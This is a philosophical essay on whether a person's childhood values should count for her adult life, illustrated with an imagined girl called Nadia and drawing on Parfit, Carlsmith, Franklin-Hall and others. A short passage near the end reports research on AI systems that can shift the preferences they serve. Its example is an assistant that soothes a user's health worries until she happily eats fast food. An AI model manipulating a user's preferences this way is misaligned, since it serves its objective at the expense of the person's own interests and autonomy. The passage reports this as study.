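Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her informed self wants for her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate. Rosati therefore defends a requirement with two tiers. Something can be good for a person only if:

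- she would care about it for her actual self under certain improved conditions; and
- when thinking under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself under those improved conditions.

Ordinary optimal conditions are ones that people can reach. The person isn't upset and has taken in the information available to her. For Nadia, this might be a Saturday morning after breakfast, with the rabbit on her lap and a parent to answer questions.

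Rosati's second tier matters here because it lets the actual earlier self, a seven-year-old, veto improvements that a philosopher would choose for her in the other tests. Nadia would probably accept some improvements. If her mother offers to explain whether stuffed rabbits get lonely, Nadia will want to know, and the answer will matter to her. But suppose her mother says that a very wise grown-up Nadia, who has stopped needing the rabbit, thinks it will be fine in the attic. Nadia might answer that of course somebody who didn't love the rabbit would say that. She accepts corrections to her factual beliefs but not the replacement of her feelings, so she would approve only of changes that learning the facts could bring about. The facts might persuade her to practise draughts and win fairly, but they probably wouldn't lead her to care about bridges.

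Four years later, at eleven, she might give a different answer. She already cares what the older girl at the model-making club thinks of a joint, although she can't see why it matters. An adviser who resembled that girl would have some authority with her. So even under Rosati's requirement, whether the earlier self would agree depends on how old she is.

Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. This answer helps even with a child like Nadia, who at seven may be a bad loser but wish she were a good sport. If that wish counts among her motives, an informed version of her can start from it, and wishing to be a good sport is closer to valuing achievement than wishing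 to win is.

A child with a veto may refuse good information for a silly reason, such as hearing it from her brother. Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions rule out some of these refusals. But those conditions are themselves mildly idealized, and someone has to decide what counts as optimal.

### Galaxy Joe and the novel that makes egoists

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about how to make that decision. It examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. Without the "because", her idealized attitudes could merely reflect a value that was already there.

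Suppose a robot called Clippy has the instruction "maximize paperclips" stored in one place. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check that the instruction hadn't changed. The calculation about the blackbirds treated Nadia similarly, keeping the numbers she gave to the tree and the lawn fixed while she learned more. Carlsmith assumes that real people have no separate store of values like this, and that their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together. If so, we can't test an idealization by checking that it preserves their true values, because on the view he is examining, their true values are whatever the idealization produces.

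A fully informed self could want something very odd. A person with full information would need an enormous mind, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal beyond saying that it is something like happiness, and he thinks creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can at least see the appeal of the puppies. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious, or he may have lost his way, and Carlsmith wonders whether there is any fact about which. He also doubts that someone deciding whether to put down a dog should ask a galaxy-brained version of the dog.

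Thirty-year-old Nadia is to her seven-year-old self as galaxy Joe is to Carlsmith, though the gap is smaller. If the child asked what was so good about a well-made joint, the adult might have to say that it was a bit like winning. But the comparison is too favorable to galaxy Joe. The child can reach the adult's outlook by growing up in the ordinary way, and people she already trusts have similar outlooks, whereas Carlsmith has no such connection with galaxy Joe.

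His more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Being fully informed would seem to include reading it. Afterwards she would say that the book had opened her eyes, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. More facts about the book wouldn't help, because she already knows what it would do to her and still doesn't know whether to trust the result.

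### Three ways to choose an idealization

Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for a process we could choose without consulting the person's attitudes, since a fully informed person isn't missing anything the world could teach her. But she still has to resolve conflicts among her values, and if knowing a few facts couldn't by itself tell her what to want, knowing all of them won't either. For example, she must decide how much weight to give a simple principle against her feelings about particular cases, and the example of science can't settle that if there is no independent truth about values. The facts also can't show that she should decide when she is calm or full of sympathy, so building either condition into the test is already a value judgment.

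Another option is to use the person's actual attitudes about how she should reflect. Carlsmith finds three faults with this. First, her attitudes may conflict. At seven, Nadia thinks both that her mother knows best and that nobody else can tell her what to love. Second, it is unclear why her views about reflection should outrank her other attitudes. If she wants to crow over her brother and wants not to want this, both are still desires, which was Watson's complaint against Frankfurt. Third, this option makes her infallible about the method, so a child who believed that asking her brother was the best way to settle any question would be right, however badly his advice turned out.

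The remaining option, rejecting that method because Nadia wouldn't choose it if she were better informed, appeals to her idealized attitudes and is circular. We have to know how to idealize her before we can find out which idealization she would choose if she were idealized. Carlsmith thinks that requiring her to approve of a process after going through it is a test far too easy to satisfy. Nadia would probably be glad of her upbringing whether it had made her an engineer or a property developer. Adding more checks doesn't help much, because even if ten copies of Nadia thought about the matter for a thousand years, someone could still say that a hundred copies would have done it better.

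### Two outings in opposite orders

Carlsmith also worries that the order in which people learn things could change the values they end up with, even if they all eventually learn the same things. Suppose an aunt takes seven-year-old Nadia on two outings. One is to a workshop, where an engineer breaks up a nearly finished model because one joint is weak, while the engineer's small son waits by the door in his coat. The other is to a sports day, where Nadia wins the sack race and her friend comes last and cries.

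Each outing could teach Nadia something about doing things well or about standing by people. Suppose she starts with no leaning towards either. She takes the most obvious lesson from the first outing, which is achievement if it is the workshop and loyalty if it is the sports day. She then interprets the second outing through the value she has just acquired. Each lesson adds 1 to the strength of the value it concerns.

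| Order | What she thinks first | What she thinks second | Achievement | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, then sports day | "She wants to get it right." | "My friend needs more practice." | 2 | 0 |
| Sports day, then workshop | "I don't like winning if she cries." | "That boy has been waiting for ages." | 0 | 2 |

Both girls began as the same child and saw the same things. If the aunt describes a woman who works all weekend on a bridge while her friend struggles with a sofa, the first girl approves and the second doesn't. So there is no single answer to what Nadia would endorse if she had been on both outings.

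The ice-cream tester dealt with order effects by varying the order and having the taster rinse her mouth. That works when the taster has a stable liking for each flavour that the toothpaste only masks. But Nadia's first outing changes her before the second, so there may be no stable preference to uncover. Averaging the two orders gives each value a score of 1, which is a tie. Telling each girl about the other might make her less sure of herself, but she would still use her current values to decide how much that should matter.

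Real children go on thousands of outings, and early differences may fade. Under this invented rule they never would, because every further outing would add to the leading value. If children instead always took the obvious lesson, both values would end at 1 in either order. The example shows that full information needn't produce a single verdict, but it doesn't show how often children's values depend on order in this way.

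### What the informed selves agree on

A defender of the hypothetical test can hope that the differences would disappear with enough reflection, and Carlsmith allows that they might. He also thinks complete agreement may be unnecessary, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair rules out baldness. His idealized selves can disagree about a great deal, but no remotely plausible one would devote its resources to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did.

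Neither of Nadia's two informed selves wants to beat her brother if he loses on purpose. The first wants to play well, and the second no longer thinks that winning matters so much. Both would therefore reject the bare wish to win, and if someone has explained about stuffed animals, neither will worry that the rabbit is lonely. But they still disagree about whether bridges should come before friends. The child's hypothetical endorsement could then be firm on some points and divided on others, and Nadia at thirty would be wrong to claim it for her whole way of life.

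crazy88 and the co-author suggest letting different informed versions of a person vote and bargain, as in a parliament. They were writing about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for AI systems guided by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Since they only wanted evidence about what people value, and not a definition of value, they could tolerate some error. The proposal avoids Sobel's amnesia, because no member has to live every life. But each member may then misjudge the lives she hasn't lived, and they might still agree that the original person would be better off dead. Someone also has to choose the members and the voting rules. If most of the seats go to Nadias who visited the workshop first, achievement will win.

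A reader of Carlsmith's essay prefers small steps, in which each slightly improved self approves of the next. This is appealing because it resembles growing up. Nadia at seven might happily leave a decision to Nadia at eight, who would leave it to Nadia at nine, and so on until she is thirty. But even if every Nadia trusted the next, the seven-year-old could still be horrified by the thirty-year-old. The reader admits that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, and that early ones can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

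### Choosing which advice to take

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has the final say. He treats his idealized selves as possible advisers, and he can decide how far to trust each of them. A friend was upset to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. What a person would value under certain conditions is one more fact about her, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. In his view, people partly create their values by making such choices, and they can't postpone all of them until they have complete information.

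One worry is that a choice made without any standard is arbitrary. Carlsmith says he hasn't worked out an answer, but he thinks these choices differ from picking between two identical things because the person isn't indifferent. Nadia's choice may not be arbitrary, because she makes it in light of values she already has, even if they don't determine the result.

Carlsmith is writing about adults who can consult their advisers now. At seven, Nadia can't choose among women she won't be able to imagine until she is older. So at thirty she has to decide which version of the child to listen to, and she could easily pick the one who went to the workshop first and approves of everything. It would be fairer to start with the version that changes the child least, a girl who knows the rabbit isn't lonely but still wants it on a shelf.

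## How much should the earlier self's verdict count?

Suppose Nadia at thirty listens to this slightly better-informed version of her younger self, who wants her rabbit on a shelf and a game of draughts every day for the rest of her life. Nadia has to decide whether these wishes give her any reason to act. Most people think it wise to take account of what they will want later. Some theories go further and hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If these theories are right, it isn't obvious why a wish should stop counting just because she no longer has it.

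### A birthday on the roller coaster

Richard Brandt posed the problem with a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but, when the day comes, doesn't want to at all. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes what would follow if the boy's wish still counted. The man would have to put up with the ride for the boy's sake, much as people save money now for their old age. He would have more reason to satisfy a wish he had held for thirty years than one he had held for ten. It would even be imprudent not to keep track of how long he had wanted each thing.

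Brandt once defended a desire-based account of welfare but came to think that no version of it could handle changing desires. Chris Heathwood illustrates the problem with a man who has wanted rock music on his fiftieth birthday all his life but, a week beforehand, starts wanting easy listening instead. Heathwood thinks the objection succeeds, but that the theory should be improved rather than abandoned. One obvious improvement is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. Easy listening would then be better for the man. But this version dismisses every wish a person no longer has, including those she meant to be honoured even if her feelings changed.

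### Wishes meant to last

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming by then. Many desires for things people expect to enjoy are like this. The boy's wish is very likely one of them, since he pictured himself screaming with delight. Parfit contrasts this with meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows the desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then.

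We can test a desire by asking the person, while she has it, whether she wants the thing even if she later stops wanting it. Asked at seven whether she wants to play draughts at thirty even if she finds it boring, Nadia will probably say no. Asked whether she wants to keep her rabbit even if she stops caring about it, she will say yes, and perhaps add that the rabbit will need her most then. So at seven she accepts that her adult self may give up draughts if she loses interest, but not that she may give up the rabbit.

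That doesn't yet show that the adult has a reason to keep the rabbit. Between the ages of 7 and 24, what Parfit most wanted was to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if his desires later changed. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Most of us would find it hard to believe that the old desire still gave him a strong reason to write poems.

In another of his examples, he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a fund for it. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If past desires count equally, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of concern could outweigh everything he now wants or will ever want. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying.

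Parfit argues against the theory that a person has most reason to do whatever is best for her over her whole life, with every period counting equally. Its defenders can accept the conclusion about Venice, or they can say that past desires don't count. But Parfit asks why, if it matters that a desire is past, it shouldn't also matter that a desire is in the future. Nadia pays into a pension for herself at seventy, whose tastes she can't predict, so she needs some reason to treat that older self better than herself at seven. She could say that the pension will make the older woman warmer and better fed, whereas nothing she does now can make the girl feel any happier. This argument works well for comfort but is less convincing for the girl's wish about the rabbit, because the rabbit is still in the attic and Nadia could fetch it.

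### Changing one's mind about what matters

Parfit treats a desire differently if it rests on an ideal or a judgment about what is worth wanting. If a person loses the desire because she now rejects that ideal or judgment, she can usually ignore the earlier desire. Suppose Nadia at seven wanted to beat her brother partly because she thought winners were better people. At thirty she thinks this is false, so she has no more reason to act on that belief than on any other she has given up.

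The same reasoning applies to values a person doesn't hold yet. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel about a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he is convinced that those later values are worthless, he can't give them the same weight as his present ones merely because they will be his. So Nadia at seven may be ignorant, but she isn't irrational just because she refuses to defer to the woman with the attic.

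Sometimes a person thinks a change of mind has made her judgment worse. Parfit mentions that many poets choose worse and worse poems in successive editions of their selected poems. A poet who knew this was happening to her should trust her earlier choices. But she would then still believe what she used to believe, even if she cared about it less.

More generally, it seems arrogant for Nadia to assume that she is right now and was wrong at seven. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but he sees no reason to apply it only to one's own past. If Nadia has to give other values equal weight because she may be mistaken, she should include the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right as she is. Her opinions about bridges at seven would not carry much weight among all of these.

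### Keeping some past wishes

Franklin-Hall reports that Krister Bykvist compares the earlier and later self to two people. It would be unfair to count what Anna wants for Ben's life if Ben wants something different for himself. Bykvist thinks it is just as unfair to count what an earlier self wanted for a later self's life when the later self objects. So the man can stay off the roller coaster. But past wishes can count if nobody objects, for example when the person has died or is in a coma. Nadia doesn't object to putting the rabbit on a shelf, so on Bykvist's principle the girl's wish might be a reason to do it.

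Bykvist also thinks that a desire matters more the longer someone has held it. Franklin-Hall objects with the case of a patient who is now permanently unconscious. For many years the patient wanted doctors to prolong his life whatever happened, but he changed his mind last year. Giving more weight to longer-held desires favours the wish he gave up.

In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, Dorsey (2011) considers someone who wants in 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012, comes to hate the idea during 2011, and then has to climb it anyway. Dorsey argues that a desire theory should count something as good for a person at the times when she desires it. On this view, the climb benefits the climber in 2010 but not in 2012. Similarly, if Nadia fetches the rabbit at thirty, she makes her life at seven go slightly better. Many people accept something like this about the dead, odd as it sounds.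 Parfit, for instance, thinks we could defend the claim that his life would have gone less well if Venice were destroyed after his death.

Dorsey's later work limits any reason Nadia might have to spend her thirties improving her childhood, if she can still improve it. He thinks people may favour the present and future for some goods, but should count all times equally for the success or failure of long-term projects. His reason is roughly that Nadia expects her later selves to continue what she is doing now, so she owes her earlier selves the same cooperation.

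*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) rejects this answer. It argues that past effort matters when a person can still change what that effort contributes to her life as someone who pursues long-term aims. If Nadia struggled through three years of maths as a teenager, she can make that effort the start of a career by building bridges, rather than part of a project she abandoned. She can't do much for the seven-year-old, because the girl had few long-term projects and played draughts for fun. On either theory, then, the teenager has a stronger claim on Nadia than the child.

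In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that each of the positions open to people who think morality is about satisfying preferences creates new problems.

### Has she changed her mind, or lost it?

Franklin-Hall asks when a person's past values still affect what is good for them now, using two examples of people with dementia. Ms Bell loves giving family heirlooms to her neighbours, though keeping them in the family used to matter a great deal to her. Mr Amato, who once thought privacy essential to a dignified life, now wanders half-dressed around his care home and doesn't seem to mind.

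On what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, a person's former values have no bearing on her present interests. Rebecca Dresser, who defends this view, says it is nonsense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. On the Status Model, which Franklin-Hall attributes to Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, a person's present outlook has sole authority until she loses a certain capacity, after which her former values have authority instead. For Dworkin, that capacity is having a coherent view of what makes one's life as a whole good. Jaworska sets a lower threshold. She first proposed the ability to value anything, and later the ability to care about anything, in the way Nadia cared about her rabbit.

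Franklin-Hall thinks the Status Model is wrong to treat a person's outlook as all or nothing. At 85, Ms Bell has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's version of the model, it no longer matters for her good where the heirlooms go. Suppose that by 88 she can't care about anything. On that version, it now matters again. It would be strange for her interest in the heirlooms to vanish and then return just because she stopped caring about other things.

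Franklin-Hall argues against the Presentist Model by imagining a father, Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. If only his reaction at that moment counts, her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have reacted if he had felt like himself. He says that once we look to someone's settled values rather than her passing moods, it is a short step to counting values that a disease has taken from her. That seems a bigger step than he suggests, because Jay still wanted forgiveness while he was ill, whereas Ms Bell may no longer have her old concern at all. A presentist could accept Franklin-Hall's verdict about Jay and still reject it about Ms Bell.

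On Franklin-Hall's own view, the Revision Model, present values normally have authority because making up one's mind takes time, and a later judgment is supposed to replace an earlier one. If we weigh a friend's old opinions equally against her new ones, we ignore that she has changed her mind. This doesn't require that people always become wiser, and an observer may still reasonably think that someone's values have got worse.

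This reason applies only if she really has revised her values. To have done so, she must be answerable for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she no longer thinks as she did. She needn't have decided to change. Franklin-Hall describes Don, who meant to stay a bachelor for life but found himself with a wife and child, and is now very happy. His old outlook feels alien to him, but he can still see the appeal of having no family responsibilities, so his present values are a revision of his old ones.

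If dementia has destroyed Ms Bell's ability to understand why the heirlooms mattered, she hasn't revised that value. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark about such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". Her old value is still her last real verdict, so it continues to count, alongside the pleasure she now takes in giving things away. To settle conflicts between the two, Franklin-Hall suggests asking what Ms Bell as she was before her illness would want if she were watching her present self with sympathy and knew she was about to take that self's place.

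### From dementia to childhood

Franklin-Hall mentions children only in passing, so applying his model to Nadia is an inference. She seems to resemble Don more than Ms Bell. She still understands why the rabbit mattered: she had had it for as long as she could remember, and she could tell it things she told nobody else. She can also give a sensible reason for no longer sleeping with it. Her present values therefore count as a revision of the girl's, and the girl's verdict has no separate authority over what is good for Nadia at thirty.

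Loving a rabbit at seven could be the beginning of a view about loyalty. One might object that a child has nothing to revise, because Franklin-Hall thinks valuing something involves judging it worthwhile, and Nadia may simply have loved the rabbit. But he also allows that people can start from unreflective attitudes when they make up their minds.

Adults who can't understand their childhood passions are a harder case for the model. Suppose a man finds a box of bottle tops that he spent a summer sorting when he was six, and can't imagine what the appeal was. If he never revised that value, the model might seem to imply that he still has an interest in bottle tops. Franklin-Hall has two ways to avoid this. First, he says that if we value an activity for how it makes us feel, the value stops being relevant when the activity no longer has that effect. Second, he says that a person with total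 amnesia but no other impairment is still answerable for her values, because she can consider the reasons for her old ones once somebody tells her about them. Presumably the man could do the same if someone explained why he had liked the bottle tops.

Dementia and childhood also differ in which self understands more. Ms Bell understood both outlooks best before her illness, while Nadia understands both best as an adult. To adapt Franklin-Hall's imaginary meeting to Nadia's case, we should ask her at thirty what she would want for a seven-year-old whose place she was about to take. She would want the rabbit kept on the bed, not sent to the attic, and her brother to stop letting her win.

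So the adult's values can have authority over the adult's life without determining what was good for the child. If Nadia's parents had thrown the rabbit away when she was seven, reasoning that she wouldn't miss it at thirty, they would have been wrong about what was good for her then. They still had to consider her future. Franklin-Hall says that people who make decisions for children have to balance the children's present interests against interests rooted in the outlook the children will have later.

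### Giving each self a vote

Richard Pettigrew would give the girl some say over Nadia's adult life too. He developed his view while deciding whether to adopt a child, and summarises it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He thinks a person facing such a decision should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self makes the decisions for now, but she has to give some weight to future selves because her decisions affect them. She may also have to give some weight to past selves if their sacrifices put her where she is. Pettigrew allows her to favour her own values slightly, but he doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get.

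Suppose Nadia at thirty could spend the next five years playing draughts professionally or continue as an engineer. The seven-year-old would give draughts 10 and engineering 2. The thirty-year-old gives them 1 and 9. If $w$ is the weight of the earlier self and $1 - w$ the weight of the later self, the totals are:

$$\text{Draughts} = 10w + 1(1 - w) = 1 + 9w$$

$$\text{Engineering} = 2w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 7w$$

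Draughts wins only if $1 + 9w > 9 - 7w$, so $w$ must be above 1/2. The girl would need more say over Nadia's thirties than Nadia herself. Gratitude is unlikely to justify that, since the girl gave up very little for her. The teenager who struggled with maths gave up more, and she would favour engineering.

A past self with very little weight can still change the decision when the present self hardly cares. Suppose the thirty-year-old gives 5 to leaving the rabbit in the attic and 4.8 to putting it on a shelf, where it will gather dust. The girl she used to be gives the attic 0 and the shelf 10. The shelf then wins as long as the girl's weight is above about 2 per cent. This seems a more attractive use for Pettigrew's proposal than choosing a career, since most people would go to a little trouble for the child they used to be, but few would change jobs for that child.

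These sums assume that the later self's values don't depend on what she chooses. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set the standard. Nadia's case could be the opposite. After five years of professional draughts, she might love it and give it 9, just as she would give engineering 9 if she stayed in it.

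Bykvist answers that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what it is prudent for her to do. One way to apply this is to ignore what the engineer thinks of draughts and compare how each life would seem to the woman leading it. The two lives then tie at 9 each. If we count only these two ratings and the child's, giving the child's any weight at all decides in favour of draughts. Which later self we consult can therefore matter more than how much weight we give the earlier one.

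### Whose ten is bigger?

The calculation also assumes that a point means the same thing to both selves. A child who says she loves draughts "a million" isn't measuring the strength of her preference. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* calls comparing the strength of one person's preferences at different times a notorious challenge, and sets the problem aside.

Only the gap between the two options' scores matters here, and it happens to be 8 for both selves. If each of the girl's points is worth $k$ of the adult's, draughts has the higher total when $w$ is above $1/(1 + k)$.

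| What one of the girl's points is worth | Her converted scores (draughts, engineering) | Weight she needs for draughts to win |
|---|---|---|
| Half an adult point | 5, 1 | More than 2/3 |
| One adult point | 10, 2 | More than 1/2 |
| Two adult points | 20, 4 | More than 1/3 |

So a weight of 0.4 would be enough for the girl if her feelings were twice as strong as we would infer from her numbers, but not if her numbers were accurate. To get around this, we could let each self's scale run from the worst life she can imagine to the best. But the best life Nadia can imagine at seven may consist of draughts, her rabbit and no bedtime, and it isn't clear that this should count for as much as the best life an adult can imagine. We could also ask what each self would give up for what she values. The girl might sacrifice a month of puddings for draughts, and the woman a year's salary for engineering,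 but then we would need to compare how much the puddings matter to the girl with how much the salary matters to the woman.

There may be a right conversion that we can't measure. If there isn't, the threshold of 1/2 only reflects the numbers we chose. Either way, the arithmetic helps show which assumptions the answer depends on, but it doesn't establish how much Nadia owes her childhood self.

Researchers who want AI systems to act on people's preferences must also decide which preferences count, because a system can change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight standards and find faults in all of them. A system that goes by a person's initial preferences may stop her from outgrowing them, while one that goes by her final preferences has an incentive to change her until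 she approves. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well, but it soothes her worries about health instead, and she ends up happily eating fast food. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, define reflective endorsement by whether a person's final preferences support the course that events took. Alice's would, so this test can't protect her by itself. Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast a system may shift what someone wants.

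### Being glad afterwards

Later approval can be a poor guide even when nobody has set out to produce it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines the argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." This is often a good argument for going to the dentist, but Harman shows that it can also fail. She discusses a case of Parfit's in which a fourteen-year-old girl is deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she can give a child a better start. If she has the baby now, she will love him and be glad that she didn't wait. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that she should have a baby at fourteen.

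Harman argues that love can make it reasonable to prefer how things turned out, even if another choice would have been better. The mother's preference depends on her attachment to this particular child. Before she conceives, there is no such child for her to love, so she can't use that attachment as a reason to conceive him.

Much of Nadia's approval works the same way. She is glad that she became loyal partly because she loves her two friends, and that she cares about nature partly because she loves one wetland. Someone who told her at seven that she would be glad of all this would have been right, but would have given her little reason to prefer this future to one in which she became equally attached to other people and places.

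Dorsey describes a pilot called Faith who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will radically and permanently change what she values. Suppose the pill would make her content to remain a pilot, with no regrets. Dorsey thinks people sell themselves short when they adjust their desires to fit the world instead of changing the world to fit their desires. If he is right, Faith should follow her current values, even though the values the pill would give her would be easier to satisfy.

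The Revision Model is consistent with this. Franklin-Hall gives a person's present values authority over what is good for her now. He also says that someone answerable for a change may have exercised her judgment well or badly. Nadia's values can therefore be the right guide to her life at thirty even if she acquired some through careless thinking.

Nadia can try to separate her approval from her attachments by imagining a seven-year-old niece who also hates losing. If she hopes the girl will come to care about playing well, that hope doesn't come from love of her own friends or bridges. Her answer still relies on her present values, as any answer must. But she may find that she is less keen for her niece to become an engineer than glad to be one herself.

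R. Jay Wallace goes further than Harman in connecting love with what a person can regret. In *The View from Here* (2013), he argues that when we are deeply attached to a person or project, we affirm their place in our lives, which commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it. He discusses Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who deserts his family to pursue his art. If Gauguin succeeds and his painting gives his life its meaning, he may be unable to wish, all things considered, that he had stayed at home. He can still admit that he wronged his family, because on Wallace's view being unable to regret a decision doesn't justify it.

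Wallace accepts that people's attachments may commit them to affirming events they ought to deplore, because many of the things people love would never have existed without some past injustice. Some readers find this too strong. They think a person can love the result and have mixed feelings about its causes. But Wallace's distinction between affirming a decision and justifying it doesn't depend on how many of those causes a person must also affirm.

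For example, suppose Nadia's parents promised never to make her change schools but broke the promise when she was eleven, and she met one of her two friends in her new class. At thirty, she can't wish they had kept the promise, because that would mean wishing away the friendship. She can still tell them they shouldn't have broken it. If they answer that it worked out for the best, she can point out that they didn't know she would make a friend there.

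## How can growth be told from manipulation or loss?

Nadia's parents broke a promise about her school, but they weren't trying to change what she cared about. Suppose instead that her father had failed to become an engineer and decided that his daughter would be one. He was warm when she talked about bridges and cold when she talked about anything else. He hid the birthday invitations she received and told her that the other girls found her dull. At thirty, this Nadia loves designing bridges, is glad that she does, and thanks her father for it.

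Her approval is as sincere as that of the Nadia who grew up normally, so we can't tell the two apart by their retrospective endorsement. Thinking harder may not help her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), a manipulated or oppressed person's judgments about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires themselves. Being glad in hindsight is a poor reason for making a choice, and it is equally poor evidence of how someone acquired her values. Some philosophers therefore examine the process that produced the value.

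### Sour grapes

Value change can go wrong even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls preferences adaptive when people have fitted them, without noticing, to what they can get. He worried about what such preferences meant for utilitarianism. If a fair society is one that satisfies people's wants, the fox loses nothing when others keep the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

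Nadia might do the same. When she is twelve, her coach drops her from the swimming team, and within days she thinks that swimming and swimmers are boring. Suppose instead that she has to stop because a doctor says chlorine is damaging her ears. She admits that she'll miss swimming, and joins a model-making club that meets twice a week, hoping to mind less. Elster calls this second process character planning, and he doesn't think it threatens her autonomy, roughly her ability to govern her own life. Sour grapes usually involves lowering one's opinion of what is out of reach, and people tend to go too far, as Nadia does when she decides that swimmers are boring too. Character planning more often involves coming to value what is available more highly.

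These are only typical signs. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) looks for the underlying difference between adaptive preferences and character planning, and rejects several candidates. Character planning has causes too, so causation can't be the problem. Nor can a lack of awareness, because people get hungry and sleepy without planning to and are no less autonomous for it. Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while in character planning a person's preferences about her own preferences do the shaping. Against this, Colburn uses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to be obedient. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants to have no disobedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses the first desire. Her preferences about her own preferences are doing the shaping, as in character planning, yet she may want to be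 obedient only because her society offers independent women so little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists preferences unconsciously adapted to oppressive conditions among the hard cases that feminists have widely discussed.

Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have covert explanations. An explanation is covert if it has to stay hidden from the person because it would stop being the explanation once she saw it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. Someone who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but she'll need another reason, such as liking the taste, or she'll regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, Nadia can't easily go on finding swimming boring while thinking "swimming is boring because the coach dropped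 me", but she can think "I go to the model club because of my ears" and keep going.

Colburn's standard gives the right answer about the swimming team, but it seems too strict. Suppose that at nine Nadia liked maths mainly because her teacher laughed at her jokes. She would have said that numbers were fun, and if someone had told her the real reason, she might have lost interest. By Colburn's standard, her liking for maths lacked independence. Yet few parents would be alarmed, since it kept her doing maths until she found out what was good about it. Children probably acquire many of their interests this way.

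Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't. If Nadia calls swimming a waste of time but still admires her cousin for swimming the Channel, she has changed her opinion of swimming without changing her reasons for valuing it. But a thorough case of sour grapes could pass this test, because Nadia might stop admiring her cousin as well.

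### Would she disown the value if she knew its history?

John Christman's test for whether a desire is a person's own takes into account how she came to have it. In his 1991 version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she was paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been. The test also requires that nothing stopped her from reflecting, and that her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

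Christman's later account (2009), as set out in Quante's *Autonomous by Default* (2013), is based on how a person would feel about a value after reflecting on its history. She must be able to act on the value and reflect critically on it. If she did reflect on it in varied circumstances, knowing how she came to have it, she wouldn't be alienated from it. Alienation means both feeling and judging that the value can't be part of a life story she finds acceptable. Nothing may distort her reflection.

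The two versions of Christman's test can give different results for the same childhood change. He wrote the 1991 version for desires that people acquire, but one can extend it to desires they lose. At seven, Nadia would have fought any growing indifference to the rabbit, so the loss fails the 1991 test, which is closer to asking the earlier self. At thirty, she knows how it happened and isn't alienated from her present feelings, so the loss passes the later test, which is closer to asking a later self who knows the facts.

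Learning how a value was formed can change whether a person still endorses it. If the Nadia with the manipulative father finds the birthday invitations while helping him move house, she might give up engineering because she can no longer look at a drawing without wondering whose ambition it is. She might also be furious with him and go straight back to working on her bridge. In the second case, she rejects what he did without disowning the value, which Christman's test allows. It would be a mistake to discount her interest in bridges because her father wanted it too.

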